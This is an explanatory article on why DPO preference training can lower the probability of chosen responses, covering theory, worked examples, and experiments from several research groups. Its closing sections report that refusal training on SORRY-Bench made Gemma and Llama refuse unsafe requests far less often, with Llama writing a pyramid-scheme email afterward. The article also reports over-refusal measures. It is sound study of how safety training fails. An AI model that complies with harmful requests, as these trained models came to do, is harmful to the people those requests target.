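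Both results are about simplified models. In a real network, many layers of weights produce the hidden embedding, so training can't adjust it directly. Updating all those weights can move it much further than the formula suggests, or in a somewhat different direction. Even within the simplified model, the balance between the two parts depends on the relative scale of the unembeddings and the hidden embedding, which can't be inferred from the probabilities. Doubling every unembedding and halving the hidden embedding leaves all scores unchanged, but makes the part due to moving the hidden embedding four times larger and the other part a quarter as large. The theory therefore identifies what can cause a fall, but the probabilities alone aren't enough to predict whether a particular model will show one.

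### Shared words in longer responses

When responses are longer, training can make the chosen response less likely even if the hidden embeddings are frozen. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so an update that makes a word less likely in the rejected response can also make it less likely in the chosen one.

The simplest case is a pair of responses that differ in only one word, which isn't the last. Pal and colleagues analyzed such pairs in early 2024, and Yuan and colleagues then worked out the effect of one DPO update at each position.

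Before the point of difference, both responses have the same words in the same context. Their gradients cancel, and nothing changes. At the point of difference, the log-probability of the chosen word rises in proportion to $1 - p_+ + p_-$, the same factor as for a one-token answer with a frozen embedding. (The published formula has the signs of the two probabilities swapped, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

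After that point, the two responses have the same words again, but the preceding text differs. DPO pushes each shared word up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues assume that the two contexts share their adjustable scores, so the two pushes act on the same numbers and largely cancel. The net push follows the larger gradient. Following Pal and colleagues, they also assume that the model gives each shared word at least as much probability after the chosen text as after the rejected text, and every alternative word at most as much. The gradient is then smaller for the chosen response, so the net push on the shared words is downward.

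If there is only one alternative word, the change works out as

$$-2\,(1 - q_+)(q_+ - q_-)$$

in the same units as before, where $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the probabilities of the shared word after the chosen and the rejected text. With $q_+ = 0.9$ and $q_- = 0.7$, each shared word loses 0.04. If the differing words have probabilities of 0.6 (chosen) and 0.3 (rejected), the chosen one gains 0.7, and it takes 18 such shared words to cancel the gain. Later in training, when the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.01, the gain is only 0.03, and a single shared word outweighs it. As the model learns the distinction, the benefit of further training shrinks, while the cost can persist in words that have nothing to do with the distinction.

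Under the formula, a word loses no probability if the model is certain of it after the chosen text ($q_+ = 1$). If the model finds the shared words more likely after the rejected text than after the chosen text, they gain probability instead.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with tweets that people had labelled as positive or negative. The chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. They varied only the wording around the label:

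| Style | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Effect of DPO on its log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | rose |
| Short ending | Positive sentiment. | fell |
| Long ending | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | fell more |

The gradients behaved as the theory requires. For the single-token labels, the cosine similarity of the chosen and rejected gradients (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) soon dropped below zero and stayed there. When the labels had endings, the similarity was positive, and it was higher for the longer ending. The researchers also compared the gradients word by word in a fourth style, "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement". The similarity was below zero between "positive" and "negative", and close to 1 for some of the identical words.

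This is good evidence for the effect of shared endings, because the four styles express the same judgement about the same tweets. The responses also differ in total length, but any extra words outside the label are shared words.

The single-token result may seem to conflict with the Persona runs, in which larger models trained on single tokens showed steep falls. Yuan and colleagues' theorem for single tokens can't resolve this apparent conflict, because it assumes that the hidden embedding is frozen, and GPT-2's could change during training. When the embedding can change, Theorem 4 allows either outcome.

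The two groups measured differently, which explains part of the conflict. The Persona figures are the largest drops between any two steps. In four of the six main cases, the chosen token was still more likely at the end of training than at the start, as GPT-2's single-token labels were.

The tasks also differ. The tweet labels "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, so the nearest equivalent in the Persona experiments is "Yes" over "No". On that pair, probability moved from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word, which a test that tracks one exact token would also count as a fall. GPT-2 had to give different labels to different tweets, whereas each Persona run repeated one pair 100 times. Repetition lets the hidden embedding drift far in one direction. In the tweet data, pairs that prefer "Positive" and pairs that prefer "Negative" push the embedding in opposite directions, which should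 limit any shared drift. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes or whether model size matters.

Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to longer responses, where the formula also includes the inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses. Their CHES score is based on these inner products.

### Other pairs in the dataset

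In ordinary training, a model learns from thousands of pairs, and an update on one prompt affects the answers to others. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 8 gives the size of this effect for one-token answers. Take a prompt $x$ with chosen token $y^+$, and another prompt $\tilde x$ with chosen token $\tilde y^+$ and rejected token $\tilde y^-$. In a dataset of $N$ pairs, the second pair adds

$$\frac{\tilde c}{N}\;\alpha\;\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$$

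to the rate of change of $\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$, where $\tilde c$ is the factor $c$ for the second pair and

$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+ \mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Razin and colleagues found that the hidden embeddings of two prompts from the same dataset almost always have a positive inner product. In the Persona data they used, this held for every pair of prompts in all three models. The sign of the effect therefore depends on $\alpha$.

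Take "No" as the chosen token for $x$, and let the model currently give "No", "Never" and "Yes" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on that prompt. Other pairs then have these effects on it:

| Preference on the other prompt | $\alpha$ | Effect on "No" |
|---|---|---|
| No over Yes | +0.5 | up |
| Yes over No | −0.5 | down |
| Never over Yes | −0.2 | down |
| Yes over Never | +0.2 | up |

The top two rows are as expected, but the others are less intuitive. Training on a pair that favours "Never" over "Yes" makes "No" less likely, even though the preference agrees with "No" in meaning, because it promotes a competing token. Training on a pair that favours "Yes" over "Never" makes "No" more likely, because "Never" is currently a stronger competitor than "Yes". This part of the formula depends only on which tokens coincide and how likely each one is, not on what they mean.

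A training pair with two unrelated tokens makes the chosen token for prompt $x$ less likely whenever the pair's own chosen token is more likely than its rejected token on $x$. The effect of a single pair can be tiny, but there may be thousands of such pairs. The effect can also grow during training, because training on these pairs tends to make their chosen tokens more likely on $x$ too. These interactions pass through the shared unembeddings, so with several prompts in the dataset, the chosen token for $x$ can become less likely even if all the hidden embeddings are frozen. Proposition 3 holds only for training on a single pair.

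Theorem 8 probably leaves out much of the interaction between prompts in a real model, where the same weights produce every prompt's hidden embedding. The simplified model gives each prompt its own embedding, which training on other prompts can't change.

The experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, described above, used a real network and full-length responses. Updates on single pairs mostly raised the probability of the chosen responses, but one combined update on all pairs lowered it for many of them. The paper attributes this drop to similarities in meaning between responses.

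However, some of the fall after the combined update may be due to step size rather than interference between pairs. According to the paper's formula, the combined update adds up the gradients of all pairs without dividing by their number, so its step may be much longer than that of any single update. A long step can lower a probability that a short step in the same direction would raise. The paper's theorem doesn't help to separate these two explanations. It predicts that the probability of a response that wins every comparison in the data will always rise, because it leaves out the inner products between the gradients of different responses. The combined update shows that this prediction fails, and interference between pairs is a plausible reason. Repeating the update with the gradients averaged would show how much of the fall is due to interference.

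### How the earlier explanations hold up

Razin and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues suggested limited model capacity as one cause in 2024. A model with too few parameters can't satisfy all the preferences in a dataset, so the chosen responses lose some probability. This can't be the general explanation, because Llama-3-8B had only one pair to learn when its probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. A capacity limit might still add to the fall on large datasets, which the one-pair experiments don't test.

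Tajwar and colleagues also suggested the number of training examples as a cause, because they had observed that larger datasets made the fall worse. One pair is enough to cause a fall, but Theorem 8 shows how more pairs can deepen it, even if none of them contradict each other.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had emphasized the SFT phase, and there is a good argument for their explanation. Suppose SFT has made the model reproduce exactly the distribution from which the chosen responses come. No other model can then give those responses a higher average log-probability, so any change that DPO makes to the model's distribution must lower that average. Real SFT doesn't achieve an exact match, but it brings the average closer to its maximum, from which it can fall much further than it can rise.

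When Razin and colleagues skipped SFT, though, the chosen token's probability still fell at some point in all six combinations of model and pair. The largest drop was smaller without SFT in four of them and bigger in the other two. SFT can evidently make the fall much worse. In OLMo trained on "No" over "Never", the largest drop was 0.84 with SFT and 0.13 without. But in Gemma trained on "Yes" over "No", it was 0.22 with SFT and 0.58 without.

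Pal and colleagues attributed the fall to pairs with a small edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. They showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it, and the GPT-2 experiment supports this finding. To test whether it holds more generally, Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by edit distance relative to length. They trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs, from the most similar to the least. In almost every group, the chosen responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases were minor.

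The position-by-position analysis helps explain why edit distance predicts so little. Two responses have the same edit distance whether they differ only in the first word or only in the last. If only the last word differs, there is no shared ending to lower the chosen response's probability, but if only the first word differs, nearly the whole response is a shared ending. Edit distance also ignores how likely the model finds the shared words, which is needed to predict whether they will lose or gain probability.

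## Why can the lost probability go to the opposite answer?

When DPO moves the hidden embedding to separate "No" from "Never", the scores of all other tokens change too. The lost probability can go to "no", "Yes" or an unrelated word, depending on how each token's unembedding aligns with that movement.

### Which tokens gain most

Razin and colleagues calculate this in their Theorem 5, using the same simplified model as in Theorem 4. For any token $z$ outside the pair,

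$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_z = c\,\big[\langle W_z,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle + k\big]$$

$$k = (p_- - p_+)\|h_x\|^2 - \sum_{z'} p_{z'}\langle W_{z'},\, W_+ - W_-\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The term $k$ is the same for every token outside the pair, so it affects whether these tokens rise or fall but not their order. The order depends only on the inner product. The tokens that gain most in log-probability are those whose unembeddings align best with the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

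Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unembeddings encode meaning linearly, which roughly means that a direction can represent a property such as agreement. Subtracting one unembedding from another cancels whatever the two tokens share. "Yes" and "No" share a capital letter and the lack of a leading space, but differ in meaning. Subtracting "No" from "Yes" should therefore leave a direction that favours other spellings of "yes", which did gain probability in the Persona runs. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so much of it may cancel. What remains could reflect emphasis, or a property with no obvious name, and "Yes" may well have more of it than "No".

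Theorem 5 ranks gains in log-probability, while the Persona tables rank gains in probability. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has become a thousand times more likely, but it would still almost never appear in the output. Early in training, the noticeable gains in probability go mainly to tokens whose probability was not already negligible.

This difference could explain why "Yes" gained probability first in OLMo and "_no" later took nearly all of it. Suppose "Yes" starts with a probability of 0.1 and "_no" with one in a million. If each step raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and that of "_no" by 2, "_no" needs about 11.5 steps to overtake "Yes", and until then the model appears to be moving toward the opposite answer.

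### An example in two dimensions

Suppose three tokens have these unembeddings: "No" is $(-1, 0)$, "Never" is $(-2, 0.5)$ and "Yes" is $(1, 0)$. A higher first coordinate means more agreement, so "Never" is a stronger "no" than "No" is. A hidden embedding of about $(-1.04, -6.24)$ gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Suppose also that training changes only the hidden embedding, so that we can isolate the effect of moving it.

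For "No" over "Never", the direction of movement is $(-1, 0) - (-2, 0.5) = (1, -0.5)$. Adding this vector once to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2.25 and that of "Yes" by +1. The probabilities become:

| Unit steps | No | Never | Yes | No ÷ Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.87 | 97 |

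Training separates "No" from "Never" by moving the hidden embedding away from "Never". Because "Never" is a stronger "no", this also moves the embedding towards "yes". With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.633 and then to 0.576, so the model learns the comparison better with each step even though it ends up answering "Yes".

At first, about two thirds of the probability that "Yes" gains comes from "Never". Once "Never" has little probability left, almost all of the gain comes from "No".

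If "Yes" is the rejected answer instead, the direction is $(-1, 0) - (1, 0) = (-2, 0)$, and a step of 0.5 along it changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by +1, +2 and −1. Their probabilities become 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. "No" still loses some probability, but it goes to "Never", so the displacement is benign. With the same three vectors, the lost probability can therefore go to an answer with a similar or opposite meaning, depending on which answer "No" is compared with.

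The outcome also depends on holding the unembeddings fixed. If they trained at the same rate as the hidden embedding, "No" would rise at first, because this hidden embedding is long. With the unembeddings four times longer and the hidden embedding four times shorter, "No" would fall again. The example therefore shows only that similar answers can produce a flip.

### What the measured vectors show

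Razin and colleagues explain flips by splitting $W_+ - W_-$ into a part along $W_+$, the chosen token's own unembedding, and a part at right angles to it. Only the rejected token contributes to the part at right angles. Tokens that align with it can gain even if they have nothing in common with the chosen token, or mean the opposite. The researchers measured the length of both parts for their six main cases. The last column here adds how often an answer with the opposite meaning was among the three largest gainers after five steps of DPO:

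| Model | Chosen over rejected | Length along chosen token | Length at right angles | Runs with an opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 1.53 | 2.01 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 1.62 | 2.26 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.94 | 2.57 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.16 | 3.14 | at most 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.49 | 0.71 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.67 | 0.71 | at most 2 of 5 |

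The most striking case is when Gemma is trained to prefer "No" over "Never". Almost none of the difference between the vectors for these two answers lies along the vector for "No", so training moves the hidden embedding in a direction almost unrelated to the answer it is supposed to promote.

The part at right angles is longer in all six cases, as the explanation requires, but that includes the three cases without a flip. Its relative size doesn't predict the outcome either. It is about 20 times as long as the other part in Gemma, where flips were rare, and 1.4 times as long in OLMo, which flipped in every run. In Llama the ratio is higher for the harmless pair than for "Sure" over "Yes". A long part at right angles is also unremarkable in itself. If two unrelated tokens had unembeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, the two parts would be equally long, and they nearly are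 for "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama.

Comparing lengths also ignores whether the part along the chosen token points toward that token or away from it. In the two-dimensional example, this part has length 1 and the part at right angles has length 0.5, so by this measure the example looks safer than any of the real cases. The probability still goes to the opposite answer because the longer part points away from "No". It points away whenever the rejected unembedding extends further in the chosen token's direction than the chosen unembedding does.

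Even the sign isn't a reliable guide, because it depends on where the origin of the space lies. Adding $(3, 0)$ to all three unembeddings in the example changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between "No" and "Never". But it changes the vector for "No" to $(2, 0)$, so the part of the difference along that vector now points towards "No" instead of away from it.

A more informative measurement would be

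$$\langle W_{\text{Yes}} - W_{\text{No}},\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

which doesn't depend on the origin. If it is positive, moving the hidden embedding to favour "No" over "Never" raises "Yes" relative to "No". In the example it is 2. One can calculate it from a model's weights without any training, and repeat the calculation for every token in the vocabulary to see whether the predicted ranking matches the tokens that actually gain. Razin and colleagues report the two lengths but not this ranking, so their central claim about where probability goes has had less direct testing than their claim about why it leaves.

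Even a correct ranking wouldn't be enough to predict a visible flip, because the starting probabilities determine which gains in log-probability become large gains in probability. Gemma often flipped when the researchers skipped SFT but rarely flipped after it. Their SFT stage was short and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so it can hardly have changed the unembeddings, but it did change the hidden embeddings enough to alter the starting probabilities.

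### The squeezing account

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation of where the lost probability goes. They argue that pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever output was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

This derivation uses a classifier with a fixed hidden embedding and covers only the push against the rejected token. An update of size $s$ lowers that token's score by $s(1 - p_-)$, where $p_-$ is its probability, and raises the score of every other token $i$, with probability $p_i$, by $s\,p_i$. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. With probabilities of 0.8 for "No" and 0.1 each for "Never" and "Yes", an update of size 1 against "Never" changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by +0.8, −0.9 and +0.1. The probabilities become 0.92, 0.02 and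 0.06, so "Yes" loses probability even though its score rose.

Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely token other than the rejected one always gains probability. If all tokens start out equally likely, all the others gain equally. If one token starts with most of the probability, nearly all the others fall. They fall further when the rejected token is already unlikely, because it has little probability to lose and the leading token's gain comes from the others instead. When a dataset's responses come from people or other models, the model being trained may assign low probability to both responses in a pair, so the chosen one can fall along with everything else.

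To test this account, the researchers trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on samples of 5,000 preference pairs. On 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and scrambled words. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, some after a brief rise. At each position in the chosen response, the researchers then took the model's most likely token given the preceding words. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

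Two further results fit this account. Longer SFT, which makes the model's distribution more peaked, led to steeper falls in probability during DPO. In another test, the researchers included the rejected responses in SFT, so those responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The probability of other responses then fell more slowly, and the probability of the most likely tokens rose more slowly. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the supposed cause.

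The rise in the most likely tokens' probability shows that the model's predictions became more peaked. It doesn't show that the originally most likely tokens gained probability, because Ren and Sutherland identified the most likely token again as the model changed. In the two-dimensional example, the highest probability also rises overall, from 0.80 for "No" to 0.87 for "Yes", so this measure would count a flip as squeezing. The most likely tokens also don't form an answer that the model would give, since each is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response. None of the tracked response types was specifically the opposite of the chosen one, so the experiment doesn't directly test flips.

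### What each account predicts for "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing account leaves out the half of the DPO update that pushes towards "No". This half raises the score of "No" by $s(1 - p_+)$ and lowers the score of every other token $i$ by $s\,p_i$. For one-token answers, this exactly cancels the advantage that squeezing gives to likely tokens. Only the scores of "No" and "Never" then change, so "No" can't lose probability when the hidden embedding is fixed.

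The table below compares the predictions for an update of size 1 from two starting points. Each entry gives the final probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes", in that order. The last row uses the vectors from the two-dimensional example.

| Update | Start at 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | Start at 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Push against "Never" only, hidden embedding fixed (squeezing) | 0.92, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.26, 0.03, 0.71 |
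| Both pushes, hidden embedding fixed | 0.94, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.56, 0.03, 0.41 |
| Both pushes, only the hidden embedding moves | 0.51, 0.02, 0.47 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.93 |

If the squeezing account is right, "Yes" should gain most when the model already gives it a higher probability than "No". If "No" is more likely, "No" itself should gain. On the embedding account, "Yes" can become the most likely answer even if it starts with a low probability, provided that its unembedding points in the right direction.

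The published Persona tables list gains but not starting probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether "Yes" was already the most probable answer in OLMo when it began to rise. Later in the same experiments, though, probability evidently went to tokens that had not been the most probable, which fits a moving hidden embedding much better than squeezing. In Llama without SFT, "Sure" was clearly in the lead at step 5, so squeezing should have raised its probability further, but "_certain" had overtaken it by step 25. In OLMo, "_no" gained 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or less.

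Ren and Sutherland concede that the two pushes cancel when both responses have the same context, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ. One-token answers always have the same context, the prompt, so by their reasoning squeezing shouldn't explain the "No" and "Never" result. Squeezing is much more plausible in longer responses, because the contexts differ after the first differing word, and a push against a later word of the rejected response has no matching push in the same context. Ren and Sutherland regard the two groups' conclusions as largely in agreement, although Razin and colleagues present theirs partly as a correction.

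When the unembeddings can change too, each update tilts $W_+ - W_-$ slightly towards the hidden embedding. This tilt favours tokens outside the pair that already have high scores, so likely tokens can gain an advantage over time on the embedding account too. How quickly they do so depends on the lengths of the vectors.

Later work has extended the squeezing account to other kinds of training. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, applies the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of a model's own answers to a prompt. He also cites the results of Razin and colleagues among the unexpected failures that such a framework should help explain. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, use the framework for models that process images as well as text. They weakened the push against rejected responses that already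 had very low probability. On a standard image-captioning benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 142.6, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. This suggests that pushing against unlikely responses is a problem for large models too. But the better captions could have several causes, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

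### When other pairs favour the opposite answer

In a dataset with many prompts, "Yes" can gain for a much simpler reason, which is that other pairs promote it. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 9 covers this case for one-token answers. Apart from a term that is the same for all tokens, a pair on another prompt $\tilde x$ adds

$$\frac{\tilde c}{N}\,\big(\mathbb{1}[z = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[z = \tilde y^-]\big)\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$$

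to the rate of change of $\ln \pi(z \mid x)$. If the two hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, as they almost always do within a dataset, each pair that prefers "Yes" on another prompt also promotes "Yes" on this one. Each pair that rejects "Yes" has the opposite effect. A dataset in which "Yes" is usually the chosen answer therefore pushes towards "Yes" even on prompts where the right answer is "No". No special relation between "No" and "Never" is necessary.

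Ren and Sutherland observed something similar with full-length responses. During SFT, the chosen answer to one training prompt kept becoming more likely as an answer to other prompts, where it made no sense. They suggest that this contributes to some kinds of hallucination. But during DPO, these misplaced answers lost probability along with the other tracked responses, so any upward effect on them was too weak to outweigh the general fall.

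### From single tokens to whole responses

Most answers are longer than one token, and the theory becomes much less informative for them. Theorem 7 gives the rate of change for a whole response $z$ whose first token differs from the first tokens of both responses in the pair, which also differ from each other:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(z \mid x) = c\,\Big[k' + \langle W_{z_1},\, W_{y^+_1} - W_{y^-_1}\rangle + \sum_{i,j} b^+_{ij}\langle h^z_i, h^+_j\rangle - \sum_{i,j} b^-_{ij}\langle h^z_i, h^-_j\rangle\Big]$$

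Here $k'$ is the same for all such responses. The model predicts the $i$th token of $z$ from the hidden embedding $h^z_i$, and the $j$th tokens of the chosen and rejected responses from $h^+_j$ and $h^-_j$. The first inner product is the one from Theorem 5, applied to the first tokens only. The sums compare every position in $z$ with every position in the chosen and rejected responses, so if all three have 100 tokens, there are 20,000 comparisons.

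Each comparison has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the tokens at the two positions and on the model's predictions there. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 at both positions. The coefficient is 0.32 if both responses continue with the more likely token, and −0.48 if they continue with different ones. Similar hidden embeddings can therefore raise or lower the probability of $z$, depending on the exact tokens.

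Razin and colleagues found that, on average, more than 69% of the corresponding coefficients for the chosen response's own probability were positive, which gives a usable rule of thumb. They know of no such pattern for other responses. Theorem 7 can in principle give the rate of change for any response that meets its conditions, but it doesn't show what kind of response will gain probability, or whether that response will be similar or opposite in meaning to the chosen one.

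The simplified model also leaves out much of what might cause a flip in a long answer. It has a separate hidden embedding for each piece of preceding text. Since $z$ differs from both training responses at the first token, it shares only the prompt's hidden embedding with them, so the movement away from a stronger "no" can affect only the first token of $z$. In a real network, training can also move the hidden embeddings at later positions. Extra terms then generally raise the probability of a response that shares its opening words with the chosen response and lower it for one that shares them with the rejected response, but two answers can open with the same words and still reach opposite conclusions.

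Theorems 5 and 7 both describe the rate of change at a single moment, but the unembeddings, hidden embeddings and probabilities in the formulas all change during training. Razin and colleagues leave open how these quantities evolve over a whole run, what effect the network's architecture has, and where the probability goes in general. For the last question, they study refusals of dangerous requests instead, where it is easy to judge whether a response that gains probability is harmful.

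## Can training a model to refuse make it comply?

Developers often use preference training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is convenient for studying flips in longer responses because it is usually easy to tell whether a response declines a request or helps with it. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse more often, and both refused much less often afterward.

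### The experiment

The two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse such requests. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts, dropped 15 that lacked a suitable human-labelled response, and split the rest 85/15, into about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

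For every prompt, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were ranked higher. If both responses had the same label, PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, chose between them. They then trained the model with DPO for one epoch, or about a dozen updates, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 32 pairs per update. No helpful answer was ranked above a refusal, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain a fall in refusals.

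On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, or about 150 fewer refusals on 370 prompts. One of these prompts asked for an email promoting a pyramid scheme. Before training, both of Llama's sampled responses were short refusals, and afterwards it wrote the email.

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. With 65 prompts, a rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The Persona experiment tested only the prompt used for training, so this is the first evidence here that the damage spreads to new prompts.

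IPO gave similar results, this time at the same learning rate as DPO. Its fixed target could limit the damage, but Razin and colleagues set $\tau = 0.01$, which puts the target 50 above the reference margin. In a dozen updates, the margin may never get close enough for the target to matter.

### Pairs of two refusals

Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. The refusal rates give a rough idea of how few pairs compared a refusal with a compliant answer. The share of refusals among all responses equals the share of two-refusal pairs plus half the share of mixed pairs. For Llama, 74.4% minus 70% leaves 4.4%, so at most about 9% of pairs were mixed. For Gemma the limit is about 21%. (These are estimates, because the researchers sampled the training responses at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely responses more common,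 than the responses they used to measure refusal rates.)

Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. When Razin and colleagues broke ties at random instead of using PairRM, most of the labels were random, but the results were similar. So the fall can't be due to PairRM favouring softer refusals.

The loss also does little to preserve refusals in such pairs, because opening words that both responses share cancel out of the margin. In one of the published Gemma examples, both refusals begin "I cannot provide". The loss on this pair is the same whether the model opens with those words 90% or 1% of the time, because it depends only on how the model would continue after them. A model can therefore stop refusing altogether while its loss on such pairs keeps falling.

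This cancellation explains why the loss allows refusals to become less likely, but not why they do. Because the loss does not act directly on the probability of the shared opening, any change there must come from training on later words, which updates weights that the network uses at every position.

### How close is the parallel with "No" and "Never"?

Razin and colleagues compare these pairs to preferring "No" over "Never". In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses mean nearly the same thing, and training makes the chosen one less likely and a response of the opposite kind more likely. The comparison helps identify which data to worry about, but it explains the effect only loosely.

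Unlike "No", which has a few obvious single-token opposites, a refusal has countless alternatives, including full compliance, a partial answer with a warning, and a reply that misses the point. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, an audit of Arabic safety training, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people read 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. The readers judged 25 to be harmful, 9 to be refusals that still revealed some information, 6 to be confused or irrelevant, and 4 to be safe redirections. The proportions will differ between models, but a fall of 41 points in refusals needn't mean a rise of 41 points in harmful answers.

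A refusal rate roughly estimates the combined probability of all the responses the judge would call refusals, averaged over prompts. The chosen refusal could therefore become a million times less likely without changing the rate, as long as other refusals gained the probability it lost. In the SORRY-Bench runs, the chosen responses did lose probability on average, but that alone doesn't show where the probability went. The refusal rate also fell, which shows that much of the lost probability went to responses other than refusals.

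The theory of the previous section fits these pairs poorly too. Its formula for whole responses assumes that the chosen and rejected responses start with different tokens, but in both published examples the two refusals start with "I". Ren and Sutherland's squeezing account doesn't clearly fit better. Under that account, the most likely output should gain probability, and for most of these prompts that output was presumably a refusal.

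Another result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that probability moves to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues also trained each model on only the pairs of two refusals, and then on only the pairs of two compliant answers. Refusals fell in both cases, about as much as with the full dataset. If a compliant answer loses probability to its opposite, refusals should have risen in the second case. In both cases the two responses in each pair were alike, which supports the claim that similar pairs cause the problem. But this doesn't explain why the models became more compliant both times.

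Refusals may be fragile. Razin and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which SFT on harmless-looking data made models comply with unsafe requests. If many kinds of large change to a model's weights erode refusals, then pushing any two similar responses apart might reduce refusals, whatever the responses contain. This would also explain why random labels had the same effect. Refusals did not fall when the researchers added an SFT term to DPO, using the same pairs and learning rate, which is some evidence against this explanation. But most of the chosen responses were refusals, so the SFT term trained the models directly to refuse, and the result doesn't rule out fragility.

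### Was the training too aggressive?

The most serious objection to the experiment is to its learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and used the largest that gave stable training, meaning that the loss was lower after the epoch than before it. That rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, fifty times the rate in the Persona runs. They also tested stability less strictly than in those runs, where they discarded any run whose loss rose at any step.

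A high learning rate makes every side effect larger. It also complicates the comparison with the human-labelled pairs, each of which contained a refusal and a compliant answer. Training on those pairs did not reduce refusals, but the largest stable learning rate for them was only $10^{-6}$, so the different outcome could come partly from the rate and not only from the pairs. The run with the SFT term shows that a high rate isn't sufficient by itself to reduce refusals. Measuring refusals at each of the five rates would show whether a high rate is necessary.

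The dataset was also tiny. A developer would normally mix refusal pairs with many other pairs, which might dilute the effect or, as Theorem 8 allows, add to it. Both models were small and date from 2024. Larger models may refuse more robustly, but shared openings cancel in a model of any size.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully to align many models. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking refusal training can backfire badly, but it can't show how often this happens in practice.

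### Later safety training

In most later studies, researchers trained models to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the models usually became safer. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from families including Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen-3 and OLMo-3. Each model went through a round of SFT on general instructions, then one epoch of preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with about 27,000 samples. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage across the eight models.

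| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench prompts | 37.2–42.3 | 2.8–5.6 | 10.4–38.9 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts (XSTest) | 2.7–6.7 | 13.6–37.4 | 4.2–9.8 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 1.5–2.4 | 11.1–45.4 | 2.5–5.6 |

DPO almost eliminated unsafe answers in every model on the same benchmark that Razin and colleagues used. Garbled output would also count as safe, but the models' average helpfulness score on ordinary instructions fell only from 4.3 to 3.9 out of 5, so garbling can't account for much of the gain.

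Yet the chosen responses still lost probability, and Cherednichenko and Klypa show a pronounced decline for Gemma-2 under DPO. Displacement and better safety can evidently occur together, as expected if the lost probability goes to other safe responses. This case resembles training on "Yes" over "No" in the Persona runs, where the rejected answer had the opposite meaning and the probability went to other spellings of "Yes".

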